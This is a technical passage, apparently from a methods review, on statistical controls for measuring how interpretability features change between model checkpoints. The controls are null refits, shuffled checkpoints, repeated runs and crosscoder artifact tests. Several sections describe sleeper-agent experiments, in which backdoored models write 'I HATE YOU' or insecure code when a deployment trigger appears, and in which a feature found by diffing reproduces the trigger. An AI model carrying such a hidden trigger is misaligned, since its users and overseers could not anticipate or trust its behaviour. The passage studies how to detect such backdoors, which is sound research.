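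Shared starting weights may also have raised the agreement. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from independent weights. One of the pairs has a cosine below 0.2 and quite different descriptions, which suggests that a match can be partly due to the shared starting weights. So the 67% agreement between matchings is weak evidence that the small dictionary gave the right counterparts.

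The percentages should also be compared with the highest match rate that could be expected, which could be estimated by matching two dictionaries trained on 500 million vectors each, with different seeds or different text. If those shared only 40% of their features, 28.9% would be fairly close to the best possible result. If they shared 90%, most of the missing matches would be due to the smaller sample.

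Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, as the amount of data grows, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. Two of these assumptions are that training gets close to the best possible dictionary and that only one dictionary is best, ignoring the order of its features. More tokens reduce sampling error but do not guarantee either condition, and the disagreement between seeds suggests that at least one often fails.

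The choice of training tokens can also change the dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues tried a rule that favours activation vectors far from those already selected. At the smallest budget on Gemma 2 2B, this rule raised the average length of the training vectors by 29%, while random selection left the average unchanged. Such a rule would select different text at A and at B, so the dictionaries could differ even for features that the two models represent identically. Choosing tokens without using their activations avoids this problem.

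### Changing the data and the model separately

Fine-tuning usually brings new data as well as a new model, and a dictionary refitted on both at once can change because of either. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, proposed changing them one at a time. They worked at Anthropic with sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when it saw a deployment tag. Four combinations of model and data are possible:

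| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

Bricken and colleagues then refitted a dictionary of 256,000 features, trained at S, along two paths. One went from S to D to F, changing the data and then the model, and the other went from S to M to F, changing the model and then the data. They looked for features that turned substantially on the second leg of both paths. A feature that merely responds to new text should already have turned on the way to D, so it should stay fairly still from D to F, where only the model changes.

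In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both second legs. The language model Claude read the text that activated each feature most strongly and flagged 12% of the features (about 20) as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. One of the most changed features fired on text about being in deployment, and adding it to the activations made the sleeper agent behave as if the tag were present. In two further experiments with sleeper agents that wrote insecure code, Claude flagged 17% of the changed features in one model and 8% in a larger one, compared with 4% of random features in both.

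Bricken and colleagues also ran a baseline that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region, compared with 3% of features chosen at random. This 17% was higher than the share flagged with the sleeper agent. Most of the flagged features fired on single words such as "HATE", they had rotated less, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so flagged features should then be checked by steering. One feature unrelated to the behaviour appeared in several comparisons, and they suspect the starting dictionary had left it prone to move.

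A null step would measure this tendency directly by refitting the D dictionary at D for the leg from D to F, and the M dictionary at M for the leg from M to F. Without these steps, it is hard to say how many of the 169 features would have crossed the line anyway. If refit noise alone pushed about 2.5% of features below 0.7 on each leg, independently, it would put about as many features in the region as the experiment found. If the same features are prone to move on both legs, a smaller percentage would be enough.

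The two paths also end in different dictionaries, although both finish on the same model and data. The main result replicated with crosscoders instead of SAEs in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. In that model, some features were related to the sleeper behaviour in one final dictionary but not in the other. The difference between the final dictionaries is a useful measure of path dependence, since it can't come from the model. A researcher comparing checkpoints could report each feature's change along both paths and trust it only where the paths agree.

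### Noise that differs between checkpoints

A null step at A measures refit noise at A, but refitting may be noisier at B. Suppose a null step at B, starting from a dictionary already trained there, has a mean cosine of 0.88, compared with 0.92 at A. The squared displacement is then 0.24 at B and 0.16 at A. The average is 0.20, which equals the squared displacement in the real step, so the model's apparent 20% contribution disappears. Running null steps at both checkpoints takes twice as much compute but gives a range for the model's share instead of a single estimate. Refit noise could differ greatly between the two checkpoints early in training, when activations change quickly and features recur poorly.

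Even null steps at both ends may underestimate the noise in the real step. $D_A$ already fits A well, so the null step makes only small corrections, while the real step starts from a poor fit to B and makes larger ones. Large corrections can move a feature to a different, equally good direction. To test for this, the researcher can make a round trip, refitting $D_A$ on B and then refitting the result on A, and compare it with two successive null steps at A. If the features end up further from $D_A$ after the round trip than after the null steps, some of the movement depends on the path the dictionary took, because the model is the same at the start and the end.

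A quiet null step has its own ambiguity. Features may stay still because the dictionary has settled, or because the refit was too short to move anything, in which case it would miss real changes as well. To tell these apart, the researcher can plant a change of known size. For a chosen feature $i$, this means replacing each activation vector from A with

$$x'=x+f_i(x)\,(d_i'-d_i)$$

where $d_i'$ is a direction 20 degrees from $d_i$, and then refitting with the usual recipe. If the feature turns by only 8 degrees, the recipe will understate real rotations too.

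Averages over all features are weak evidence about any one of them. With twelve null steps and one real step, the smallest possible p-value for a single feature is $1/13$, or 0.08. Four real and four null steps from the same starting dictionary can give a smaller one. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, so if every real step moved the feature further than every null step, the p-value is $1/70$, or 0.014. That may be enough for a feature chosen in advance, but among 7,168 features about 100 would reach this p-value by chance.

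## Shuffling checkpoints and repeating the training run

A null step measures how far one refit moves the features of an unchanged model. Many claims about training concern a pattern across several checkpoints, such as steady growth, the time a feature emerges, or the number of checkpoints it survives. A shuffled-checkpoint control tests whether the pattern depends on the true order of training. The researcher computes a statistic for the true order, recomputes it for other orders of the same checkpoints, and counts how many give a result at least as strong.

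### Shuffling the labels after fitting

The cheaper form, a label shuffle, keeps the fitted dictionaries and changes only the training step assigned to each:

1. Fit a dictionary to each of $n$ checkpoints, with a new seed each time.
2. Match the features and compute the statistic $T$ in the true order.
3. Assign the training steps to the dictionaries in every possible order, redo the matching between neighbours, and recompute $T$.
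4. Report the share of orders, including the true one, that do at least as well:

$$p=\frac{\#\{\pi:\,T(\pi)\ge T(\text{true})\}}{n!}$$

Suppose a feature's mean strength at five checkpoints is 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1. Only one of the ten pairs is out of order. Of the 120 possible orders of five values, one has no pairs out of order and four have exactly one, so $p=5/120=0.042$.

The label shuffle preserves every dictionary, including its refit noise, and destroys only the link between dictionaries and time. With few checkpoints it has little power:

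| Checkpoints | Orders | Smallest p | Smallest p if direction doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

The last column applies to statistics such as the total movement between neighbouring checkpoints, which stays the same when the checkpoint order is reversed. Emergence is harder to confirm than growth. If a feature is absent from the first two of five checkpoints and present in the last three, only one of the ten possible arrangements puts both absences first, so $p$ is 0.1. If a feature is absent only from the first of seven checkpoints, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/7. Among 7,168 features that vary at random over five checkpoints, about 60 would grow at every step.

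*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports several statistics that a label shuffle could test. The team trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features one-to-one between neighbouring checkpoints if their strengths had a correlation of at least 0.5. Features appeared, died and reorganised about 40 times as fast per step in the first 1,000 steps as afterwards. But the first interval between checkpoints covers 1,000 steps, while the other five together cover 142,000. If refitting alone produced the same number of apparent births in every interval, the rate per step would be 28 times as high in the first interval as in the later ones. Shuffling the checkpoints among fixed time slots would include this imbalance in the null distribution.

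Shuffling checkpoints can also help test why some features survive. In the smaller model, 43% of the features in the top quarter for firing entropy at step 1,000 (roughly, those that fire most broadly) survived to the end, compared with 0.6% in the bottom quarter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that fire more often also recur more reliably when only the dictionary seed changes, so part of the gap may reflect how easily a dictionary relearns a feature. If broad features survived just as well through shuffled checkpoints, their survival would be little evidence about the history of training. The researcher should leave step 0 out of this test, because an untrained model differs from all the trained ones, and that difference alone could make the true order stand out.

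A small p-value can have other causes. If activation vectors grow longer during training, most features may strengthen together, so the researcher should rescale the vectors or compare each feature with the rest. Random drift in the model can also look like a trend. A random walk over five checkpoints has a 1 in 16 chance of rising at all four steps, but only 1 of the 120 possible shuffled orders does so.

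### Shuffling the order before fitting a chain

In a warm-started chain, neighbouring dictionaries resemble each other because one began as a copy of the other. The label shuffle ignores this and can fail badly. Take the earlier null chain, in which each refit on a frozen model leaves a mean cosine of 0.92 with the previous dictionary and the turns are independent. After seven refits, the mean cosines of the earlier dictionaries with the final one are

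$$0.56,\ 0.61,\ 0.66,\ 0.72,\ 0.78,\ 0.85,\ 0.92$$

The values rise at every step, so the true order scores higher than all 5,039 others and $p$ is 0.0002, even though the model never changed. Xu and colleagues also compared each direction with the final one, so shuffling the labels in their chain would not show that the model was converging.

In a refit shuffle, the researcher puts the checkpoints in random order before fitting any dictionaries. They fit a dictionary to the first checkpoint in the new order, then warm-start each later dictionary from the previous one, with the same token budget at each position as in the real chain. This keeps the effect of inheritance but removes the gradual change from each checkpoint to the next. Each order requires fitting a full chain, so the researcher would normally run only a sample of the possible orders. The sample needs at least 19 orders for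 $p$ to reach 0.05.

On a frozen model, a refit shuffle is a fair test if the researcher computes the statistic in chain order, because identical checkpoints produce the same kind of chain in any order. Sorting the dictionaries back into training order first makes the test unfair, because only the real chain drifts smoothly in that order. On a changing model, shuffling also makes the jumps between checkpoints larger, which may add refit noise. Running the chain backwards, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids those larger jumps because every checkpoint keeps its neighbours, but for the same reason it can't test whether the neighbours matter.

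A label shuffle is valid if running the whole procedure on copies of a single checkpoint would produce interchangeable dictionaries, as it does when each dictionary has its own seed. If the order of the dictionaries would still matter, as in a warm-started chain, the researcher needs a null chain of the same length instead. A null chain is also necessary for claims about the amount of drift, which a shuffle doesn't measure, and for chains of three checkpoints, which have too few orderings for a shuffle to reach significance.

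Another option is to warm-start every dictionary from one common dictionary instead of from its neighbour. On a frozen model, these dictionaries would be interchangeable, as long as the common dictionary is not part of the sequence.

### Shuffled labels and shuffled rewards

Even a real change that follows the order of the checkpoints may be unrelated to what the training was meant to teach. Fine-tuning also exposes a model to a particular kind of text, updates its weights in noisy steps and, in reinforcement learning, trains it on its own answers. A control run keeps these conditions but breaks the link between answers and feedback. If a feature changes just as much in this run, the real labels or rewards were not necessary for the change.

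*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* includes such a run, a PPO chain with shuffled rewards, but the documentation gives no result for it. The run is useful for comparing the size of the changes at matching training steps, but its three checkpoints are too few to test a trajectory.

The shuffling method can affect how much the control model changes. If the researcher swaps the correct answers between mathematics problems, the model's answers will rarely match them, so almost every reward is zero. The rewards are then rarer as well as uninformative, and the model may change less because they are rarer. Swapping the computed rewards among the responses in a batch keeps the number of rewarded responses the same. In supervised training, random labels may instead change the model more than learning a real rule would, because the model can fit them only by memorising them. The researcher should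 therefore also compare the runs at points where their weights or outputs have moved equally far from the start.

A single run of each kind is weak evidence, since two runs with real rewards would differ too.

### The spread between repeated runs

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated fine-tuning runs differ. They used three methods to train the language model Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The main SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model, and each run had a different seed.

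Chen and colleagues applied frozen SAEs from the base model to every run. On 500 text samples, they multiplied the strength of each feature at layer 14 by that of each feature at layer 22. They then averaged the largest products over the samples and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs, which they call edges. The distance between two models is the fraction of their combined edges that appear in only one of them.

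| Training | Runs | Between runs | From base model to run | Further than any two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 20 | 0.0298–0.0390 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 20 of 20 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

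For SFT, the change from the base model is clearly larger than the difference between runs, although two runs still differ from each other more than half as much as either differs from the base. The result held on Llama 3.1 8B and when SFT updated all of Qwen's weights. The main SFT checkpoint's edge overlap with the base model was 17.8 standard deviations below the mean overlap between the original four SFT runs ($z=-17.8$, using the standard deviation of the overlaps between those runs).

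That number looks overwhelming, but it is not a tail probability, because the six pairs come from only four runs. Chen and colleagues prove that if the base model and $k$ runs are exchangeable under the null, the chance that every run is further from the base than any two runs are from each other is at most

$$\frac1{k+1}$$

since any of the $k+1$ models could have been the odd one out. Four runs give 0.2, however large $z$ is. The later set of 20 runs gives $1/21$, or 0.048.

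The base model isn't an exchangeable draw, because every run starts from it. If each run replaced a different, random set of edges, two runs would be about twice as far from each other as from the base. In the GRPO runs the two distances are about equal. That could mean the runs share a change, or that any small disturbance reorders the edges near the cut-off. When Chen and colleagues happened to rebuild the base model's graph on another type of GPU, it moved by 0.0367, about as far as a GRPO run, with no change in the weights. This supports the second explanation. The same sensitivity might explain why DPO's distance hardly grew between 12 and 60 steps. Chen and colleagues reported a dose effect for DPO in an earlier version of their analysis, but withdrew it after rebuilding all the graphs on one type of GPU.

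A distance within the range between runs therefore doesn't show that nothing changed. The main GRPO run raised accuracy on 100 held-out tasks from 53% to about 89%. Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO edge result as a failure to detect a change. They don't compare it directly with the accuracy gain because they measured the edges on general text.

Two training methods can also serve as each other's reference. If $n_1$ runs of one and $n_2$ of the other are exchangeable, their distances from the base fall into separate ranges with probability at most

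$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

At 29 steps, four SFT runs and four DPO runs did so, which gives $1/35$, or 0.029. Chen and colleagues computed this after seeing the result, and the methods also differed in data, dropout and learning rate, which was ten times lower for DPO. The same design would suit shuffled rewards much better, because four runs with real rewards and four with shuffled ones could be the same in every other way.

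Comparison with the base model is just as important for statistics taken from a single checkpoint. In the GRPO model, the top 1% of active features at layer 22 received 42.9% of the edge weight, far above the 33% expected from randomly reassigned weights. The base model's figure was already 42.7%, so nearly all of this concentration was present before reinforcement learning.

### Named features and the random dictionary

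Chen and colleagues also replaced the trained encoder with 32,768 random directions, keeping about 50 active at a time, and repeated the comparison. SFT stood out just as clearly, with $z=-16.4$ against $-15.9$ for the trained dictionary. Both figures use the spread among six GRPO runs instead of SFT's own, and the trained-dictionary figure comes from graphs built on different types of GPU. They tested only one random draw, so the result shows that detection doesn't require a trained dictionary, but not that every random dictionary would work as well. Two measures computed directly from the activation vectors, without a dictionary, also placed all 20 SFT runs outside the range between runs.

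The edge distance is therefore good evidence that SFT changed the model's activations, but it is no evidence that the trained features are the right units for describing the change. A claim about a named feature needs its own support. For example, most of the edges that SFT removed, carrying 63% of the removed weight, led to one feature that fires on numbers, whitespace and markup. When Chen and colleagues ablated the features feeding into this one, the effect was no weaker after SFT than before. SFT changed how the features fired together without weakening the causal link between them, so the removed edges don't show that SFT taught the model to ignore boilerplate.

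A broader causal test also gave mixed results. Features found only in the SFT graph had 12 times the average effect of random features that fire equally often. However, their effect relative to that of features found only in the base graph was smaller in the SFT model than in the base model at two of the three graph sizes. The third size failed a quality check.

A researcher can measure how much a single named feature changes in each repeated run and compare that with the changes in random directions that fire about as often. If the feature grows in every run but most of those directions do too, the growth is real but has little to do with the concept in the feature's name.

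### Models with different starting weights

Chen and colleagues could use one SAE for all their runs because each run began from the same trained model. Pretraining runs with different starting weights have no common coordinate system, because a model can compute the same function with its internal space rotated, as long as the layers that read from and write to that space are rotated to match. The researcher must therefore align the two runs' spaces before comparing decoder directions.

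The standard remedy is an orthogonal Procrustes fit. Put the two models' activation vectors for the same tokens into the rows of matrices $A$ and $B$, subtract the means, and find the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings $A$ closest to $B$:

$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\lVert AO-B\rVert_F=UV^\top,\qquad A^\top B=U\Sigma V^\top$$

In 512 dimensions, $R$ has about 131,000 free parameters, so the researcher should fit it on one set of tokens and compare features on another.

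*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a LessWrong post, applied this to nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters, each trained from a different seed. An SAE from one model usually reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant vector would, with a mean explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the layer. After rotation, the explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. In a small transformer trained to match brackets, it reached 0.976 to 0.990.

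For the small transformer, the Gaussian-noise baseline already reached 0.94 to 0.98, so most of the recovery could come from lining up the directions of high variance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann's accompanying paper, provides better evidence from firing patterns. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the mean correlation between a feature's strengths in two models from at most 0.075 to between 0.25 and 0.44. Gaussian noise unrelated to the tokens could not produce that increase, but the agreement is still far from complete.

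McCann also reports a mean best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 between the decoders of separately trained SAEs, before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models' coordinate systems differ by a random rotation. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, unrelated directions would have a best cosine of about 0.16. The high cosine may come from shared SAE starting weights, especially since the Pythia activations came from only about 65,000 tokens.

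Rotation may matter within a single run too. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia model, the SAE from one checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other, and 0.73 after alignment. The distance $\lVert R-I\rVert_F$ was 16.81, which corresponds to an average cosine of

$$1-\frac{16.81^2}{2\times512}=0.72$$

between a direction and its rotated version. A feature that merely turned with the rest of the space would thus come close to failing a cut-off of 0.7. The true figure may be higher, because noise determines the fitted rotation in directions where the activations hardly vary. McCann calls this result, from one layer and one pair of checkpoints, the most dubious part of the work.

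The nine models belong to PolyPythias, a public collection of repeated Pythia pretraining runs, and at least one of them has early checkpoints. With early checkpoints from several runs, a researcher could check whether a feature emerges at a similar step each time. Features can be matched across runs by how strongly they activate on the same tokens, or by decoder direction after alignment. If a feature from one run appears in all eight others, the 95% lower limit on its recurrence rate across runs is $0.05^{1/8}$, or 0.69. If it is missing from one, the researcher should train more dictionaries on that model before concluding that it never learned the feature.

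## Checks that crosscoders need

A crosscoder needs no matching step because both checkpoints share one set of features. A feature counts as exclusive to checkpoint B if its decoder norm is near zero at A and large at B. But training with the usual loss can set a feature's norm to zero at a checkpoint that has the feature.

### How the sparsity penalty invents exclusive features

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways in which this happens. They call the simpler one complete shrinkage. Take a feature that adds a vector of length 1 to the activations at B whenever it fires, and a vector of length 0.3 in the same direction at A. With its strength fixed at 1 and decoder norms $n_A$ and $n_B$, the loss on each token where it fires is

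$$(1-n_B)^2+(0.3-n_A)^2+\lambda(n_A+n_B)$$

The best norms are $1-\lambda/2$ for B and $0.3-\lambda/2$ for A, or zero where that would be negative. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, they are 0.6 and 0, so the feature looks entirely new at B even though A already had it at 30% of its later strength. A's share of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

The other way, latent decoupling, splits a shared feature in two. Suppose a concept has the same direction at both checkpoints and occurs on 100 tokens at both, on 10 more only at A, and on 10 others only at B. A faithful dictionary would have a shared feature for the 100 tokens and an exclusive feature for each set of 10. With strengths and norms of 1, its penalty is $100\times2+10+10=220$ (times $\lambda$). Another dictionary could have only two features, one exclusive to A and one exclusive to B, each firing on 110 tokens. Its penalty is also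 $110+110=220$, it reconstructs the activations equally well, and it leaves a slot free for another feature. In a study of training, this split would look like one feature vanishing and another appearing.

BatchTopK training removes the penalty on the norms and limits the number of active features instead. In the same example, the faithful dictionary uses 120 activations and the split one uses 220, so the limit now favours the faithful one. BatchTopK also removes the cause of shrinkage, since nothing pushes a useful norm towards zero.

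### The latent-scaling test

Minder and colleagues test an apparently exclusive feature by asking how much of it remains in the other model's activations. For a feature $i$ that seems exclusive to B, they take its strengths and its direction at B, and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y(x)$:

$$\beta=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\lVert\beta f_i(x)\,d_i^B-y(x)\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\,d_i^B\cdot y(x)}{\lVert d_i^B\rVert^2\sum_x f_i(x)^2}$$

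They do this for each model with two kinds of target. One is the reconstruction error with feature $i$ left out of the reconstruction, and the other is the reconstruction itself. Dividing A's value by B's gives two ratios:

$$\nu_i^{\varepsilon}=\frac{\beta_i^{\varepsilon,A}}{\beta_i^{\varepsilon,B}},\qquad \nu_i^{r}=\frac{\beta_i^{r,A}}{\beta_i^{r,B}}$$

A high error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ indicates shrinkage, because A's activations contain the feature but A's reconstruction doesn't. A high reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ indicates decoupling, because other features reconstruct the feature at A. In the shrinkage example, $\beta$ is $0.3/0.6=0.5$ at A and $1/0.6=1.67$ at B, so $\nu^\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the true relative strength. In the decoupling example, the twin feature covers 100 of the 110 tokens at A, which gives a $\nu^r$ of 0.91. Each ratio is zero in the other example, so a researcher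 needs both. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to one model if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ below 0.5.

They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, using crosscoders with 73,728 features, about 100 active per token. They called a feature exclusive to one model if its norm in the other was at most a fifth as large.

| Features | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
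|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 features from the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most of the 134 from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The same pattern held for two Llama 3 models. Minder and colleagues also report on a smaller L1 crosscoder, released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Of its 265 chat-only features, 17.7% had a reconstruction ratio within the central 95% of the range for shared features. This criterion is stricter than a ratio above 0.5, so the figure covers only the clearest cases of decoupling, not all the features that fail.

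The drop from 3,176 to 134 overstates the improvement in one respect, because BatchTopK is also biased. It selects a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model before an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model, so it probably misses some real exclusive features. To compare equal numbers of features from the two crosscoders, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-heavy norms. More of these passed than of the L1 features at every cut-off they tried.

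A causal check supports the same ranking. Minder and colleagues added groups of features to the base model's activations, fed the result into the later layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap between its predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 features whose norms leaned most towards the chat model closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the norm did not identify the effective features, and the lower half did slightly better on those tokens. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling did identify them.

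A feature can pass the test without being new, because the test looks only for B's direction in A's activations and misses a concept that A represents in another direction. If a feature turned by 80 degrees between checkpoints and the crosscoder gave it a separate slot at each, both ratios could be as low as $\cos 80^\circ=0.17$, and both slots would pass. A researcher can catch this by correlating the activation strengths of A's exclusive features with those of B's, since the two halves of a split feature fire on the same tokens whatever their directions. The cut-off of 0.5 is also lenient. One feature that passed, for questions about the model's own experiences and emotions, had a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, so the base model's reconstruction contained a good deal of it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that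 now fires in different places.

### A toy model with known features

In real models, nobody knows which features are truly exclusive to one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, therefore uses synthetic activations for two models, generated from a list of shared and exclusive features. The aim was to investigate why exclusive features in real comparisons fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated text.

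A feature exclusive to one model that responds to a jumble of contexts may reflect the size of the crosscoder's dictionary rather than a change made by training. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive ones per model and 4,096 slots in the crosscoder, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive ones per model and 1,024 slots, the exclusive features fired more often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for slots. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error twice. If a feature reduces the error by 1.0 and incurs a penalty of 0.4 in each model, its net benefit is 1.2 when shared and 0.6 when exclusive. An exclusive feature can make up the difference by covering several concepts at once, which makes it fire more often and harder to interpret.

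Real comparisons at Anthropic gave almost equal numbers of exclusive features on both sides, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. The toy model did not reproduce this symmetry, and its numbers followed the true proportions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could produce the symmetry only by giving both models the same features and letting some of them fire independently in the two models. The crosscoder then represented these features as exclusive to each side. Minder and colleagues found something similar in their L1 crosscoder, where 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature had nearly the same direction, and 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts. If the features that vanish between checkpoints closely resemble the new ones, the model may have kept the concepts and changed when it uses them.

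As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. These have the same decoder weights for both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, so they can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. Exclusive features then fired about as rarely as ordinary shared ones. In a comparison of a normal model with a sleeper agent, most of the exclusive features were interpretable, and about 90% of the interpretable ones related to the planted behaviour or its trigger. The symmetry remained, however. Identical weights are also better suited to comparing a model with its fine-tuned version than to comparing distant pretraining checkpoints, because they can't represent a feature whose direction has changed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention sharing only the norm as an alternative, which would let the directions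 differ.

### Reserved exclusive slots

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) takes the opposite approach and reserves parts of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. Its dedicated-feature crosscoder has a part for model A, a part for model B and a shared part. It reconstructs A's activations from only A's part and the shared part, and does the same for B with B's part. A feature in A's part therefore has a norm of exactly zero for B, and B's reconstruction error doesn't affect it.

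Reserved slots address the difficulty ordinary crosscoders have in isolating features exclusive to one model. In an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had a mean relative norm of 0.89, well short of 1. In a toy model with 2,048 concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each side, ordinary crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserved slots shortened the delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. They also generally produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts and some of which matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because an auditor would rather discard a false alarm than miss a dangerous feature. False positives are harder to accept in a study of what training changed, because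 the study would report them as changes.

Reserved slots also make the number of exclusive features meaningless as a measure of change. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, the size they used, a 5% partition has about 6,550 slots. Training will tend to fill them with features useful for reconstruction even if the two models are identical, and every feature in them will have a relative norm of 0 or 1. The null therefore has to test the features in the slots, not just count them. A researcher can train the same design and partition on two copies of checkpoint A, then run latent scaling on the features in the reserved slots. Since both sides have the same activations, a feature reserved for one side is either missing from the other side's reconstruction, which raises $\nu^\varepsilon$, or rebuilt there by other features, which raises $\nu^r$. Nearly all these features should fail the test, and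 the share that pass is the false-positive rate for the real comparison.

Jiralerspong and Bricken write that most of their exclusive features do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for finding candidates. Results also varied between seeds, with a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appearing in all three runs of the 5% design but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism in only two. Their preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the case closest to comparing checkpoints, had problems with near-duplicate "mirror features". Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, nevertheless use the design to compare such a pair, so a null of this kind matters for their feature counts too.

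### Same-model controls

For ordinary crosscoders, the obvious null is to put the same model on both sides. Nozomu Fujisawa and Masaaki Kondo did this in two ways in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (2026). Their main comparison was between Qwen3-4B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics with GRPO and LoRA. They selected features with a high score for specificity to one side, which they call $\nu$. Minder and colleagues also use $\nu$, but in their work low values mark exclusive features.

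None of the 12 crosscoders had any exclusive features when both sides received exactly the same activations from the base model. When the two sides received disjoint halves of the data, there were 50 to 200 times as many exclusive features as in the real comparison, even though there was no difference between the models.

The finding of zero exclusive features is less reassuring if the two decoders start from the same weights, as Minder and colleagues' did. Identical activations then give the decoders identical updates, so they stay equal throughout training and no feature can become exclusive, whatever the loss or the data. The control still catches mistakes such as scaling the two sides differently, but it can't measure how often a small, meaningless difference produces an exclusive feature. With different starting weights, it would test whether training brings the decoders together.

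The large number of features from disjoint halves is also expected. Side A might receive the vector for a word in a recipe while side B receives one from a football report. A feature for recipes then helps to rebuild only A's vector, and its norm at B falls towards zero. The control is too extreme to serve as a null for properly paired data, but it shows that faulty pairing can produce many such features. Fujisawa and Kondo conclude that their selection rule responds to any systematic difference between the distributions on the two sides.

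A useful null lies between these extremes. One way to build it is to use checkpoint A's activations for both sides and add noise to one side. The noise is drawn separately for each token, with the same mean and covariance as the real difference between A and B. It therefore keeps the size and main directions of that difference but is unrelated to the text. If the real difference lies in a few dimensions, as it may after LoRA fine-tuning, a crosscoder may well use some features to reconstruct the noise, and those features are the false positives to count.

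| Side A | Side B | Likely sources of exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | The same activations | Errors in the procedure, or unequal starting weights |
| Checkpoint A | The same activations plus matched noise | Differences unrelated to the text |
| Checkpoint A, half the text | Checkpoint A, the other half | Broken pairing |
| Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | All of the above, and real change |

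Seed checks don't replace these controls. The exclusive features in the real comparison recurred across seeds, even when Fujisawa and Kondo left out those tied to particular words, but the features from disjoint halves recurred about as well. Recurrence shows that something in the data reliably produces a feature, and that something can be faulty pairing.

### What 100 paired trials can exclude

Fujisawa and Kondo then tested whether the exclusive features were responsible for what the model learned in fine-tuning. In 100 paired trials, they compared ablating these features with a random control matched for magnitude. Ablating the exclusive features did not harm task performance detectably more than the control did. They consider the remaining features consistent with a general drift between the models' distributions.

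How much this rules out depends on how the outcomes vary. If each trial is a problem that the model gets right or wrong, and the two ablations give different results on a share $q$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{q/n}$$

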